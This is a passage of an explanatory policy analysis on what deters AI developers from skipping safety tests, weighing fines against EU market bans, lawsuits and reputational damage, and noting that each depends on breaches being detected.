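Developers may fear other consequences more than fines. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and cancelled a release without an order from any court or regulator, and each decision probably cost it far more than California's maximum penalty. Its managers may have been worried about customers, lawsuits, future laws or the danger itself.

Losing access to the EU market could cost a developer more than a fine. If a developer with annual revenue of $47 billion earned a fifth of it in the EU, a ban under Article 93 would cost it about $180 million a week, which would exceed a fine of 3% of revenue after eight weeks. But a ban would also hurt European businesses that depend on the model, so the Commission would probably save it for extreme cases. The Commission would also face pressure from Washington. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890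 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

Companies that suffer harm can sue, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. If the developer skipped a test, the victim could argue that it was reckless, which could make the case much worse for the developer. But a developer pays damages only if something goes wrong and the victim can trace the harm to the developer's model. The threat of liability is also weakest for the worst disasters, because the developer couldn't pay for all the harm.

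A developer's reputation suffers only if people find out what it did. The Hugging Face attack became public because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If a developer skips a test on a model that only its own staff use, customers won't know unless an employee or an auditor tells them. Reputational damage and liability therefore depend on detection, just as fines do. They don't help an authority uncover breaches, but they add to the developer's losses once a breach is known, so an authority that can uncover breaches may not need enormous fines.
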